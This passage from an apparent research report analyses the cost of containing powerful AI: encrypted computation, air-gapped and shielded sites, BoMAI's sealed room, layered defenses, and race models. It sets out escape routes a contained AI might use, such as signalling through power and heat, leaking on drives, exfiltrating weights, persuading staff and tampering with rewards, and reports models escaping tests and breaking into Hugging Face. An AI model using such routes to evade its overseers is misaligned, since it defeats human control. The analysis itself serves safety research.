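Hiding the model would take more computation and memory. Multiplying two encrypted numbers requires a slow operation called a key switch, which a computer can skip when one of the numbers is unencrypted. Cachemir's unencrypted weights take up hundreds of gigabytes in the form the calculation needs, and encrypting them would roughly double that. The ratios in the table are therefore probably too low for a box that hides the model.

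Training takes far more computation than answering questions. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At TurboFHE's speed, one H100 would need about 350,000 years to process that much text once. Training also requires working backward through the model to adjust its weights, which roughly triples the total, to about a million years. A hundred thousand H100s that divided the work perfectly would still need ten years, for a model that was small even when Meta released it in 2024. In practice they would not divide it perfectly. Eight H100s ran TurboFHE only 3.7 times as fast as one, so developers who added GPUs to make up the lost time would pay more than the basic overhead.

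For a frontier model, suppose that ordinary training costs $100 million:

| Overhead | Cost of encrypted training |
|---|---|
| 10 times | $1 billion |
| 1,000 times | $100 billion |
| 1,000,000 times | $100 trillion |

A few companies could afford the first figure. The second would strain even the richest, and the third is roughly the world economy's annual output. At TurboFHE's ratio, the cost would be $2 trillion.

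Developers might not have to encrypt all of the training. Christiano started from a finished design that would improve itself inside the box, while the critic estimated the cost of encrypting training as well. Developers could train a model normally while it was weak and encrypt only the last stretch. If they encrypted the last 1% of a $100 million run at 1,000 times the cost, they would pay about $1.1 billion in total instead of $100 billion. At 20,000 times the cost, they would pay about $20 billion. This would be far cheaper than encrypting the whole run, but developers would have to know when the model was about to become dangerous and start encrypting before then. If they started too late, the most important part of the run would already have happened outside the box.

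### Does the cost explode?

The critic also claims that the computation FHE requires is proportional to λ⁴ × 2ᴸ, where λ measures the strength of the encryption and L is the depth of the calculation, meaning the number of operations that have to happen one after another. If this were right, each additional step would double the computation, and no chip could ever make encrypted training practical.

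The formula does not fit how FHE works now, though something like its exponential growth can occur without bootstrapping. In the whole-number scheme above, multiplying two ciphertexts produces noise with as many digits as their noise combined, so each further layer of multiplications can double the number of digits, and the key has to grow to match. Bootstrapping prevents this by repeatedly resetting the noise. Each operation then takes the same amount of computation however long the calculation has been running, and the total grows in proportion to the number of operations. The critic says that the formula includes bootstrapping, but in that case it should not have an exponential term.

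The 2026 measurements confirm this. In Fan and colleagues' most efficient version of Llama-3-8B, the nonlinear steps alone have a combined depth of 1,290 multiplications over the model's 32 layers. The whole calculation took about six minutes, whereas if each multiplication in that depth had doubled the running time, the time would have grown by a factor of 2^1,290, a number with 389 digits.

Bootstrapping accounts for 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds Cachemir takes per layer. It is part of a large, roughly constant overhead that better algorithms and chips can reduce. The critic's case against the box therefore has to rest on how large that overhead is and how slowly it is likely to fall. On current figures, the case is still strong.

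### Smaller tools for the job

Christiano thought FHE was more powerful than containment required. Cryptographers designed it so that someone could use a computer without trusting its owner. In Christiano's box, the developers own the computer and trust themselves, and they only want to prevent the program from affecting anything outside the box. He reasoned that nobody had looked for a more efficient solution to this easier problem because cryptographers weren't worried about hostile AI and the people who were worried didn't think boxes would work.

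In 2010, he guessed that an encrypted program might run a couple of billion times slower, even with dedicated hardware. That now looks much too pessimistic, at least for neural networks. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people who took the problem seriously reduced the slowdown to about 100 times, with a proof of security. That figure is still a guess, and he didn't say what the smaller tool would be.

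*A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* proposes secure multi-party computation. Several computers run the program together, and each holds a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. For example, three computers could store the number 12 as 57, −80 and 35, which add up to 12. If the shares are properly random, no two of them reveal anything about the 12. To add two hidden numbers, each computer adds its own shares, but to multiply them the computers have to exchange messages. The post argues that this method is orders of magnitude faster than FHE and does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard. The second advantage matters a great deal if the AI might be better at mathematics than any human, because it might solve a problem that the encryption relied on.

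The method replaces the mathematical assumption with trust in the operators. If enough of them combine their shares, they can read everything, and protocols that avoid unproven mathematics generally need most of the operators to be honest. The method also protects less well than FHE against side channels. Someone could record every signal from a computer running FHE and learn nothing, whereas someone who recorded the signals from all three computers holding shares could recombine the data, so those computers would have to be far apart or well shielded.

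The other main drawback of these systems is the communication they require, which distance makes worse. Fan and colleagues note that the parties must exchange many rounds of messages and large amounts of data. Yu and colleagues concede that these systems run faster than FHE on a local network, but object to the communication overhead. A developer could gain speed by putting the computers in one building, but would lose the security of keeping them in different places under different management.

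The critic of FHE considers adding multi-party computation to FHE, rather than replacing it, to keep any single group from controlling a superintelligence through its keys. The critic estimates that this would multiply the cost by another 100 or more.

Some people doubt that the problem justifies using FHE. *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption* proposed rewarding progress on faster FHE, and one commenter replied that even a tenfold overhead would be "pushing it a whole lot." The commenter expected AI systems to cause trouble through wide deployment, or through ordinary use inside the companies that build them, well before anyone could get transformative results from an AI under such tight restrictions. If that is right, FHE provides strong protection against an attack that matters little. For developers who still worry about side channels, the commenter recommended more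 mundane protection with orders of magnitude less overhead.

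## Sealing the place where the system runs

Physical isolation is a more ordinary way to contain an AI than encryption. The system runs unencrypted and at full speed, and developers inside the site can read its logs and debug it. However, they have to pay for the building and staff, and moving anything in or out takes time.

### Air gaps and the people who work around them

An air gap costs little to create, since it only requires removing the network cables and wireless hardware, but working without a network is expensive. Programmers constantly download libraries, share code and log in to remote machines. At an air-gapped site, somebody has to copy each file to a drive, check it and carry it in.

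The more often work crosses the gap, the more this slows a project. Suppose each crossing takes a day. A month-long training run that needs one delivery at the start takes about 3% longer. A programmer who needs a new delivery after every hour of work takes 25 times as long, well over the limit for medium containment. Moving the programmers inside removes most of the crossings but puts them where the system can most easily reach them.

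Any route for moving data into or out of a sealed system can also be used to breach it. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, reached computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. To get out the same way, a contained AI would need a drive to leave the sealed system, and drives have to leave if anyone outside is to see results. A data diode, hardware that physically passes data in only one direction, can bring deliveries in without letting anything out, but it does not make the outgoing results safe.

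Frustrated staff may break containment themselves. Babcock and colleagues worry about a container that is usable only up to a point, after which a researcher breaks something critical to security to get around a limitation. They expect this to happen mainly because the container doesn't work with researchers' tools or is too annoying to configure. At an air-gapped site, a researcher could cause a breach just by connecting a phone for five minutes to install one missing library. A developer who saves money on the staff who check deliveries loses security as well as time, because longer waits give people more reason to bypass the air gap. Babcock and colleagues recommend that container builders work with AI researchers and test prototypes with the tools those researchers actually use.

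### Shielding and distance

A Faraday cage, an enclosure of conductive material, blocks radio waves, so it protects against tricks like Guri's. Signals can leak through its openings, so the door needs conductive seals, the power cables need filters, and the air has to pass through narrow metal channels. Slowly changing magnetic fields get through thin metal much more easily than radio waves do, so a cage that stops radio may not stop them.

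Even a sealed data centre has to release heat, about 100 megawatts of it if the site uses 100 megawatts of power. The system inside partly controls how hard its chips work, so it could signal to somebody outside by varying the site's power use and the temperature of its cooling water, both of which can be measured. Operators could hide the changes by running useless calculations whenever the real work slackened, much as Lampson's supervisor would generate spurious disk traffic. If the real work used 60% of full power on average, keeping the site at full power all the time would raise the electricity bill by two-thirds.

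A message sent through heat or radio only matters if a person or program outside receives it. Shielding therefore helps most against a system that already has an accomplice or has planted a program on a nearby machine. A system with neither could get out more easily through the drives or the staff.

Putting the system in a remote place makes accomplices less likely. Few people have a reason to be near a data centre on a remote island, and guards can see a visitor coming. If the system does get a message to somebody on site, that person has to travel a long way before they can do much with it. These protections are worthless if the site has an ordinary internet connection. Isolation also means that experts have to be brought to the machine.

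Sealing the site also takes many people who are not experts. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time employees once holidays and illness are included. If two people must always be present, so that neither can act alone, the post takes ten. Twenty such posts would take 200 people, and the developer would have to house, transport and vet them all. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AGI might place messages where untrained personnel would see them, so the electricians and guards would need training too.

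### What theft-proof security takes

Efforts to stop spies from stealing AI models provide some evidence about the cost of a sealed site. RAND, an American research organization, grades the protection of model weights in five levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports RAND's finding that stopping theft by such states may be impossible without government help. A company might therefore be unable to reach the highest level on its own, however much it spent.

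A developer might also have to wait for hardware it can trust. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's components could have Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices inside its data centres. Bringing the supply chains to the United States would take years, and companies make and package most AI chips in Taiwan. For a developer with rivals, a delay of several years could easily matter more than the price of the site.

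RAND's levels address theft by outsiders rather than escape by the model, but the two overlap. A stolen model can run without any container, and a model may try to escape by copying its own weights out. Capping how much data can leave the site helps protect against both. If the weights take up a terabyte and the site lets out at most a gigabyte a day, a complete copy takes at least 1,000 days to leak, while the company can still send its customers over 100 million words a day.

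That protects the weights very well but does almost nothing to prevent persuasion, because a 100-character plea would use only a tiny fraction of the daily limit. A site at RAND's highest security level would be a good place to start building a container for a superintelligence, but the developer would still have to meet most of Babcock and colleagues' other requirements, such as accurate logs.

### A room with one door

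*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a sealed room to remove the AI's reason to influence the outside world. An earlier version had "Benign" in its title instead of "Unambitious."

Their AI learns by reinforcement, which means that it chooses actions to earn as much reward as it can. A sufficiently capable system of this kind might take control of whatever provides the reward, and disable anybody who could interfere. The researchers' design, BoMAI (short for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), works in episodes:

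1. An operator enters the room that contains the computer, and the door locks.
2. The AI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. The AI chooses its text to maximize the total reward for the current episode only.
4. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero for every remaining step.
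5. The operator leaves. By then, nothing that happens outside can change the rewards for that episode.

The AI would therefore gain nothing by taking over the world, even if it knew how. Because the protection comes from the AI's motives, the operator does not have to limit the AI's output to a few bits. In four hours, a person reading 200 words a minute could read 48,000 words, or more than two million bits, compared with 20 bits from the restricted Oracle.

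This leaves a loophole, because the computer stores the rewards in its memory and the AI might come to believe that the stored number is what counts. It could then trick the operator into starting something outside that later tampers with the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI can't tell from past experience whether this belief is right.

Cohen and colleagues close the loophole by making BoMAI favor world models that need less memory. BoMAI plans with whichever model it considers most probable. The researchers multiply each model's initial probability by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one-half, a model that needs ten more memory cells starts out 1,024 times less probable. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen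 until the door opens. If β is small enough, BoMAI should therefore use a model in which it cannot raise its reward by changing anything outside.

The researchers prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only such harmless models approaches one. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions during some early episodes and is needed less and less. The safety result depends on several assumptions:

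- No information leaves the room while the door is closed. The researchers designed a room to block every known way for information to travel, but a superintelligence might find an unknown one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The true model of the world is among those the AI considers. This makes BoMAI "wildly intractable," since it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.
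- Any sufficiently accurate model that gives the AI a reason to interfere outside needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, the researchers found that among above-median game-playing and control programs on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This fits the assumption but does not test it closely.

The biggest weakness is that the proof shows only that BoMAI will eventually be safe, without giving a date. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it will be safe early on, because it will learn that opening the door stops the rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is plausible for a system that starts out ignorant, but a language model trained on a large part of the internet would already know a great deal about the outside world before it entered the room. It also might not try to maximize the current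 episode's reward, since training a system on a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward.

BoMAI could also cause harm without seeking power. It earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think this problem can safely be fixed by trial and error, for example by having the AI argue against its own earlier proposals. But an operator who left the room with a convincing but badly flawed design for a chemical plant might not find the flaw until after building the plant.

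In an online discussion of the design, a commenter complained that teams racing to build AGI would not use it. The reply was that solving the race would take both technical proposals and treaties, and that people could work on them one at a time. This is a fair defense of the research, but it means accepting that the design alone would not solve the race. Every session needs an operator locked in a room, and the AI cannot use the internet or act for a customer. If one operator could manage eight sessions a day, a million sessions a day would take 125,000 operators. A frontier system would also need a sealed room large enough for a data centre, or a sealed connection to one. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still calls the algorithm impractical but argues that the design will matter once people can build general intelligence that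 runs on real computers.

### Turchin's reactor

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) collects more than 50 containment ideas and arranges them like the defenses of a nuclear power plant, so that containment does not rely on any one barrier.

| Level | Nuclear plant | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Passively safe reactor | AI that fails safely |
| Monitoring | Neutron detectors that trigger control rods | Limits on capability, and circuit breakers that halt the system |
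| Barriers | Concrete shell | Isolation from the outside world |
| Remote measures | Exclusion zone around the plant | Ways to stop an AI that has escaped |

Most of a nuclear plant's defenses stop the chain reaction from running away, because the concrete would be weak protection against an explosion. Turchin likewise thinks the main task in containing AI is to prevent unlimited self-improvement. A system that is not yet superintelligent has to improve itself without superintelligent help, and many methods of doing so would be hard to hide. Making a model of itself, for example, would more than double its use of computing power.

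The monitors would look for a "treacherous turn," the moment when an AI decides to work against its owners. Turchin argues that an AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so that decision should be visible. He concedes that it may be visible for as little as a millisecond, and that the internal processes of most current neural networks are opaque.

He also proposes using AGI as rarely as possible. If each use has a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, 1,000 uses leave a 90% chance of avoiding one. That might be enough for a research institute with a list of important questions, but not for a company. After 10,000 uses the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37%, and after a million it is practically zero. Keeping it at 90% over a billion uses would require a risk of about one in ten billion per use.

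Turchin hopes to lower the risk per use by combining many fragile measures. If five independent barriers each stopped 90% of escape attempts, only one attempt in 100,000 would get through them all. But barriers are rarely independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Unlike a nuclear reactor, an intelligent system could also deliberately look for one weakness that defeats several layers, such as an administrator who has access to all of them.

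Turchin thinks that his layers would probably hold a human-level AI but might not hold a superintelligence, and that containment will eventually fail if people keep using it. He hopes there is a range of capability in which an AI is useful but can't break out. Nobody knows whether that range exists, or how a developer would tell that a system was about to leave it. He also lists the high price and complexity of boxing among its failure modes, and notes that some researchers may refuse to box their systems.

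### What computability theory rules out

If money can buy more layers but not certainty, it is natural to ask whether certainty is possible at all. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that it isn't. In a 2016 preprint of their paper, they argue as follows:

1. To contain a machine is to stop it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and to let it act otherwise.
2. Doing this requires a procedure that takes any program and input, and correctly decides whether running them will harm people.
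3. Take any harmless program, and write a new one that runs it to the end and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if the original one eventually stops.
4. A procedure that could always detect harm could therefore also tell whether any program will stop. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that.
5. A superintelligence can run any program, and the state of the world it takes as input may contain any program. No procedure can therefore always decide whether it will do harm.

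Steps 3 and 4 are sound and follow a standard way of proving such results. The problem is the definition in step 1, which requires a container to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. Total isolation and a test that rejects whatever it can't verify both fail this definition because they also block harmless actions, which makes them less useful but doesn't make them less safe.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A timer can still stop any program after an hour because it doesn't need to predict this, though it will cut off some programs that would have finished a minute later.

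Step 5 also goes further than the proof supports. People can sometimes prove things about a particular program even when no general method exists, and a machine that can run any program is itself one particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most symbols a program of a given size can write before it stops. No general method can solve this for every size. When they wrote, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The six-state case remains open, and the record program that the preprint mentions runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, so success in a small case gives little reason for optimism about large ones.

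Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can formally verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence has powerful sensors and takes the state of the world as its input. They also argue that people will want it to work on problems too large for such restrictions, like epidemics and climate change.

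That is a strong objection to verifying the AI, but a developer could verify the barrier instead. The barrier might be a small program that controls which messages pass, and the same program can be used however complicated the AI is. In 2009, researchers finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. BoMAI's design also calls for a formally verified operating system. Such a proof holds only if the hardware works as the proof assumes, and it does not cover side channels or the people who read the messages.

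The result therefore doesn't make sealed sites pointless. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, likewise argues that the proof doesn't rule out practical safety work. In the published abstract, Alfonseca and colleagues claim only that "total containment" is impossible. The proof does rule out a perfect filter that passes everything useful and nothing harmful. A developer has to give up some usefulness to be safe, however much it spends on the building.

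### RAND's case for practical safeguards

Security engineers have never had perfect barriers, and the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater think they may not need them to defend against a superintelligent agent. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their RAND report, they hypothesize that reliable safeguards are feasible because even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They would build security on these limits, state exactly what they assume the attacker can do, and add rules that people can follow in practice.

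Their example has two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. The defenders add a measure each time they assume that AIvan is more capable:

- If AIvan can find stored keys, they move the keys offline.
- They add Faraday shielding and encryption that should resist quantum computers.
- If AIvan might even discover new physics, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and that nobody ever uses again.

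The one-time pad is an example of what the researchers mean by a limit. Without the key, every message of the same length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so AIvan can't find the right one by thinking harder. FHE offers no such guarantee, and even the one-time pad's guarantee covers only the mathematics. The American cipher machine was also unbreakable in theory, but it leaked its messages through electrical spikes.

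Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as another side channel. They argue that an AI can't be sure of persuading someone and that a failed attempt may expose it, so a sensible defense would require several people to approve anything dangerous. This should help, especially if they can't all hear the same argument. It is also one of the more expensive measures, because it requires more staff.

The example fits containment imperfectly because Alice and Bob trust each other and want to keep AIvan out, whereas a developer running a contained AI wants its answers. A one-time pad can stop AIvan from reading Bob's mail, but it doesn't help Bob decide whether to believe a message from AIvan. The hypothesis is more convincing when applied to guarding keys, weights and controls than to deciding which of the AI's answers to act on.

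The researchers want each of these defenses to make an attacker use more time, computing power or energy and to make detection more likely, so that people have time to respond. They don't promise that any of the defenses will hold forever. This is a much lower standard than the theoretical guarantee that Babcock and colleagues require of heavy containment. Vermeer and Heitzenrater say that researchers still have to formalize and test their hypothesis.

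## Why a team that pays for safety can lose a race

Every heavy containment scheme takes time or money or makes the system less useful, and whether a developer accepts these drawbacks depends partly on what its rivals are doing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Much of the later theory of AI races consists of extensions or criticisms of this model.

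### The 2013 model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

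A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. When μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. When μ is 10, it helps a tenth as much.

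### How much safety a team chooses

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team may know exactly what staff and computers it has but not know how capable it is, because it doesn't know how hard AI is to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*.

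1. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the better odds are worth ε × *se*/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases. In those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

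This holds when μ is below *en*. Above that, cutting corners no longer pays and every team chooses total safety.

With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one-half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one-fifth, and the risk is 80%. Halving the five teams' enmity lowers the risk to 60%.

Racing leaves every team worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later paper that builds on the model, gives a formula for a team's expected payoff. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the payoff is one-fifth of the expected safety. Each team therefore expects 0.04 when they race, but would expect 0.2 if all of them were totally safe.

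A team that won't compromise on safety does even worse. Suppose one of two teams chooses total safety while its rival keeps its safety level at one-half. The careful team then wins only if its capability is more than half a unit higher than its rival's, which happens one time in eight. Its expected payoff drops from 0.25 to 0.125, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the less careful team wins seven times in eight.

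The careful team does better if it can commit to total safety in advance and its rival believes the commitment. The rival then doesn't have to cut safety as much, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The rival wins two races out of three, but the risk of disaster is only about 12%, and the careful team's expected payoff rises to 0.33. So even in this pessimistic model, careful teams do badly partly because rivals can't see or don't trust their commitment to safety.

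The model's most important result for containment is that teams choose less safety when safety lowers their scores more. If total safety takes ten units off a team's score instead of one, dividing every score by ten gives back the original model with μ ten times smaller. Two teams that chose a safety of 50% would then choose 5%. Armstrong and his co-authors note that as μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all. This is the purest form of the argument from competition, because teams in the model respond to a large penalty by taking almost no precautions, rather than by adopting a less demanding form of containment.

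### What teams know about each other

In the next case, every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the second team has a reason to undercut it.

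There is also a case in between, where each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford some caution. When μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the risk of disaster is

1 − *n*μ / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

The top of this fraction is *n* times μ, though it is easy to misread as μ to the power *n*. The winner is the most capable team, so the probability density of its capability *x* is *nx*ⁿ⁻¹/μⁿ. Multiplying that by *x* and integrating from 0 to μ gives an average capability of *n*μ/(*n* + 1), and dividing this average by *en* − *e* + 1 gives the winner's average safety. With two teams and μ = *e* = 1, the winner's average capability is 2/3 and its average safety is 1/3, so the risk is 2/3, whereas the misreading would give 5/6.

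The formulas give these risks when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about where they and their rivals stand. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to drop most of its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information." It is the model's most surprising result, but also one of the first to disappear when the race lasts longer than a single decision.

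More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make a strong winner more likely, and a strong team can be careful and still stay ahead. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

### How much overhead a lead can pay for

When every team's capability is known and enmity is 1, the leader uses its whole lead for precautions. By the same reasoning, a leader that is some number of weeks ahead can use roughly that many weeks, at most, for containment.

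Suppose a team is *L* weeks ahead of its nearest rival and has *T* weeks of work left. With a containment overhead of *k*, it finishes in *kT* weeks. A rival that uses no containment needs *T* + *L*. The team stays ahead only if

*k* < 1 + *L*/*T*.

Nobody outside the companies knows *L*. One rough proxy is the median time a leader spent at the top of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which was about seven weeks in 2026. If the work takes 26 weeks, a seven-week lead allows an overhead of 1 + 7/26, or about 1.27. If it takes a year, the same lead allows only 1.13. The proxy could be wrong in either direction, since the index doesn't cover what a rival has in training.

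An overhead limit of 1.27 rules out heavy containment. It also rules out most medium containment, which has an overhead of up to about ten, if a team applies it to everything.

A team doesn't have to apply it to everything, though. If it contains only a fraction *f* of the work, that part takes *fk* and the rest takes 1 − *f*, so the total is

1 + *f*(*k* − 1).

If containment makes 2% of the work take ten times as long, the whole project takes 1.18 times as long. The team then needs just under 31 weeks instead of 26. The rival still needs 33, so the team keeps a lead of about two weeks.

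| Overhead *k* | Lead needed to contain all 26 weeks of work | Work a seven-week lead can contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.6 weeks | all of it |
| 2 | 26 weeks | 7 weeks (27%) |
| 10 | 4.5 years | 5.4 days (3%) |
| 20,000 | about 10,000 years | 3.5 minutes |

The last row is roughly the overhead of TurboFHE, so a developer with a rival seven weeks behind could not run a whole project in encrypted form and stay ahead. But at a tenfold overhead, the developer could do five days of ordinary work in nearly eight weeks. That might cover the first runs of a new model, the tests that worried Babcock and his co-authors most.

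The team must identify the five dangerous days, which is difficult. But the formula is pessimistic in three ways. It assumes that all other work stops during the contained work, although some could continue in parallel. It counts all overhead as lost time, although a rich developer could offset some of it by buying more computers, though not the delay from keeping an operator locked in a room. It also assumes that the rival takes no precautions. If both sides have the same overhead *k*, the leader stays ahead however large *k* is.

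The calculation covers only speed. A lead does not help a company that sells software if its container lets out twenty bits per session.

### Does the second team get nothing?

Losing the lead because of safety overhead matters most if there is only one prize. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), were not sure that there is only one. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and better anticipate what regulators will want. Some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

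There may be no finish line either. A Lawfare critique of the race metaphor adds that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI knowledge, so racing ahead speeds them up too, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover dominant. If that is right, a company that falls behind because of containment can catch up. But Askell and her co-authors point out that companies in an endless race would still hurry to stay in front, especially when the gaps between them are small. Other people have suggested that a sudden leap in AI progress could create something close to a finish line, though Askell and her co-authors call the case for this speculative. Such a leap is also when people would most want a strong container.

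*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. A firm that waits has time for containment, but only because a rival is taking the risk.

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses odds instead of a single decisive score. Three labs compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's final value, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a lab falls seven weeks behind two equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 31%. If it takes ten times as long to do 26 weeks of work, it arrives four and a half years late and its chance is below 1%. Gan chose the odds to make racing labs put half of their computing into research, so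 the exact figures mean little, but the general pattern seems right. If the prize depends on odds, even a team with no lead can take on a moderate overhead and keep most of its chance of winning, but a tenfold overhead on everything still leaves it with almost no chance.

### Customers, courts and regulators

In the 2013 model, nobody holds the teams accountable. Askell and her co-authors ask why drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They argue that customers, courts and regulators have made selling unsafe drugs expensive, which raises the lowest level of safety a company can get away with. These forces are weaker for AI companies because buyers can't judge how safe a complicated model is, regulators struggle to do so, and companies can move to another country.

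These forces seem even weaker for containment. A customer can notice that a product misbehaves, but can't tell whether the developer tested it in a good container. The harm from an escape may also fall on people who never bought anything. When OpenAI's models got out during tests in July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, and companies usually spend too little on preventing it because somebody else bears it. Lawsuits can partly correct that, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of being sued does little to deter the largest disasters.

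Companies have motives other than profit. Askell and her co-authors assume profit is the only one in order to describe a worst case, then warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. That warning is fair for the whole literature, because a developer who reads that rivals never pay for safety has one more reason not to pay for it.

### Does safety always slow a team down?

In the 2013 model, a team's score falls by exactly as much as its safety rises. Some parts of containment don't have this one-for-one tradeoff. Babcock and colleagues' list of requirements includes reproducible runs and accurate logs, which engineers want anyway because they make bugs easier to find. A light container might therefore take almost nothing off a team's score once the team is used to it. Encryption doesn't have this benefit, because it hides the logs.

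Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In their model, the industry spends a larger share of its money on speed when there are more firms. Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, the extra money can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of it on safety.

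When enough firms compete, they race even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Such a firm might believe that heavy containment is necessary and still not use it.

The researchers also find that a firm can get its competitors to slow down by credibly committing to go slower itself. This matches the two-team calculations above, where a believable promise of total safety cut the risk to 12%.

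Gan is much less hopeful about one lab acting alone. In his main scenario, three racing labs go from automating the work of AI engineers to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. The same limit on all three would lower the risk to 6%, so the lone lab achieves about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the whole calculation as an illustration.

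One of his results is that when safety research becomes more productive, the labs respond by racing faster, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. Light containment might have the same effect if developers took it as permission to hurry. Estimates of how much risk it removes should probably be reduced to account for this.

### Unequal teams and longer races

Real rivals rarely start from equal positions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competition over risky technology between a leading state and a laggard. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses the technology before it is safe only if it catches up with the leader. A leader with rivals like that has time for containment.

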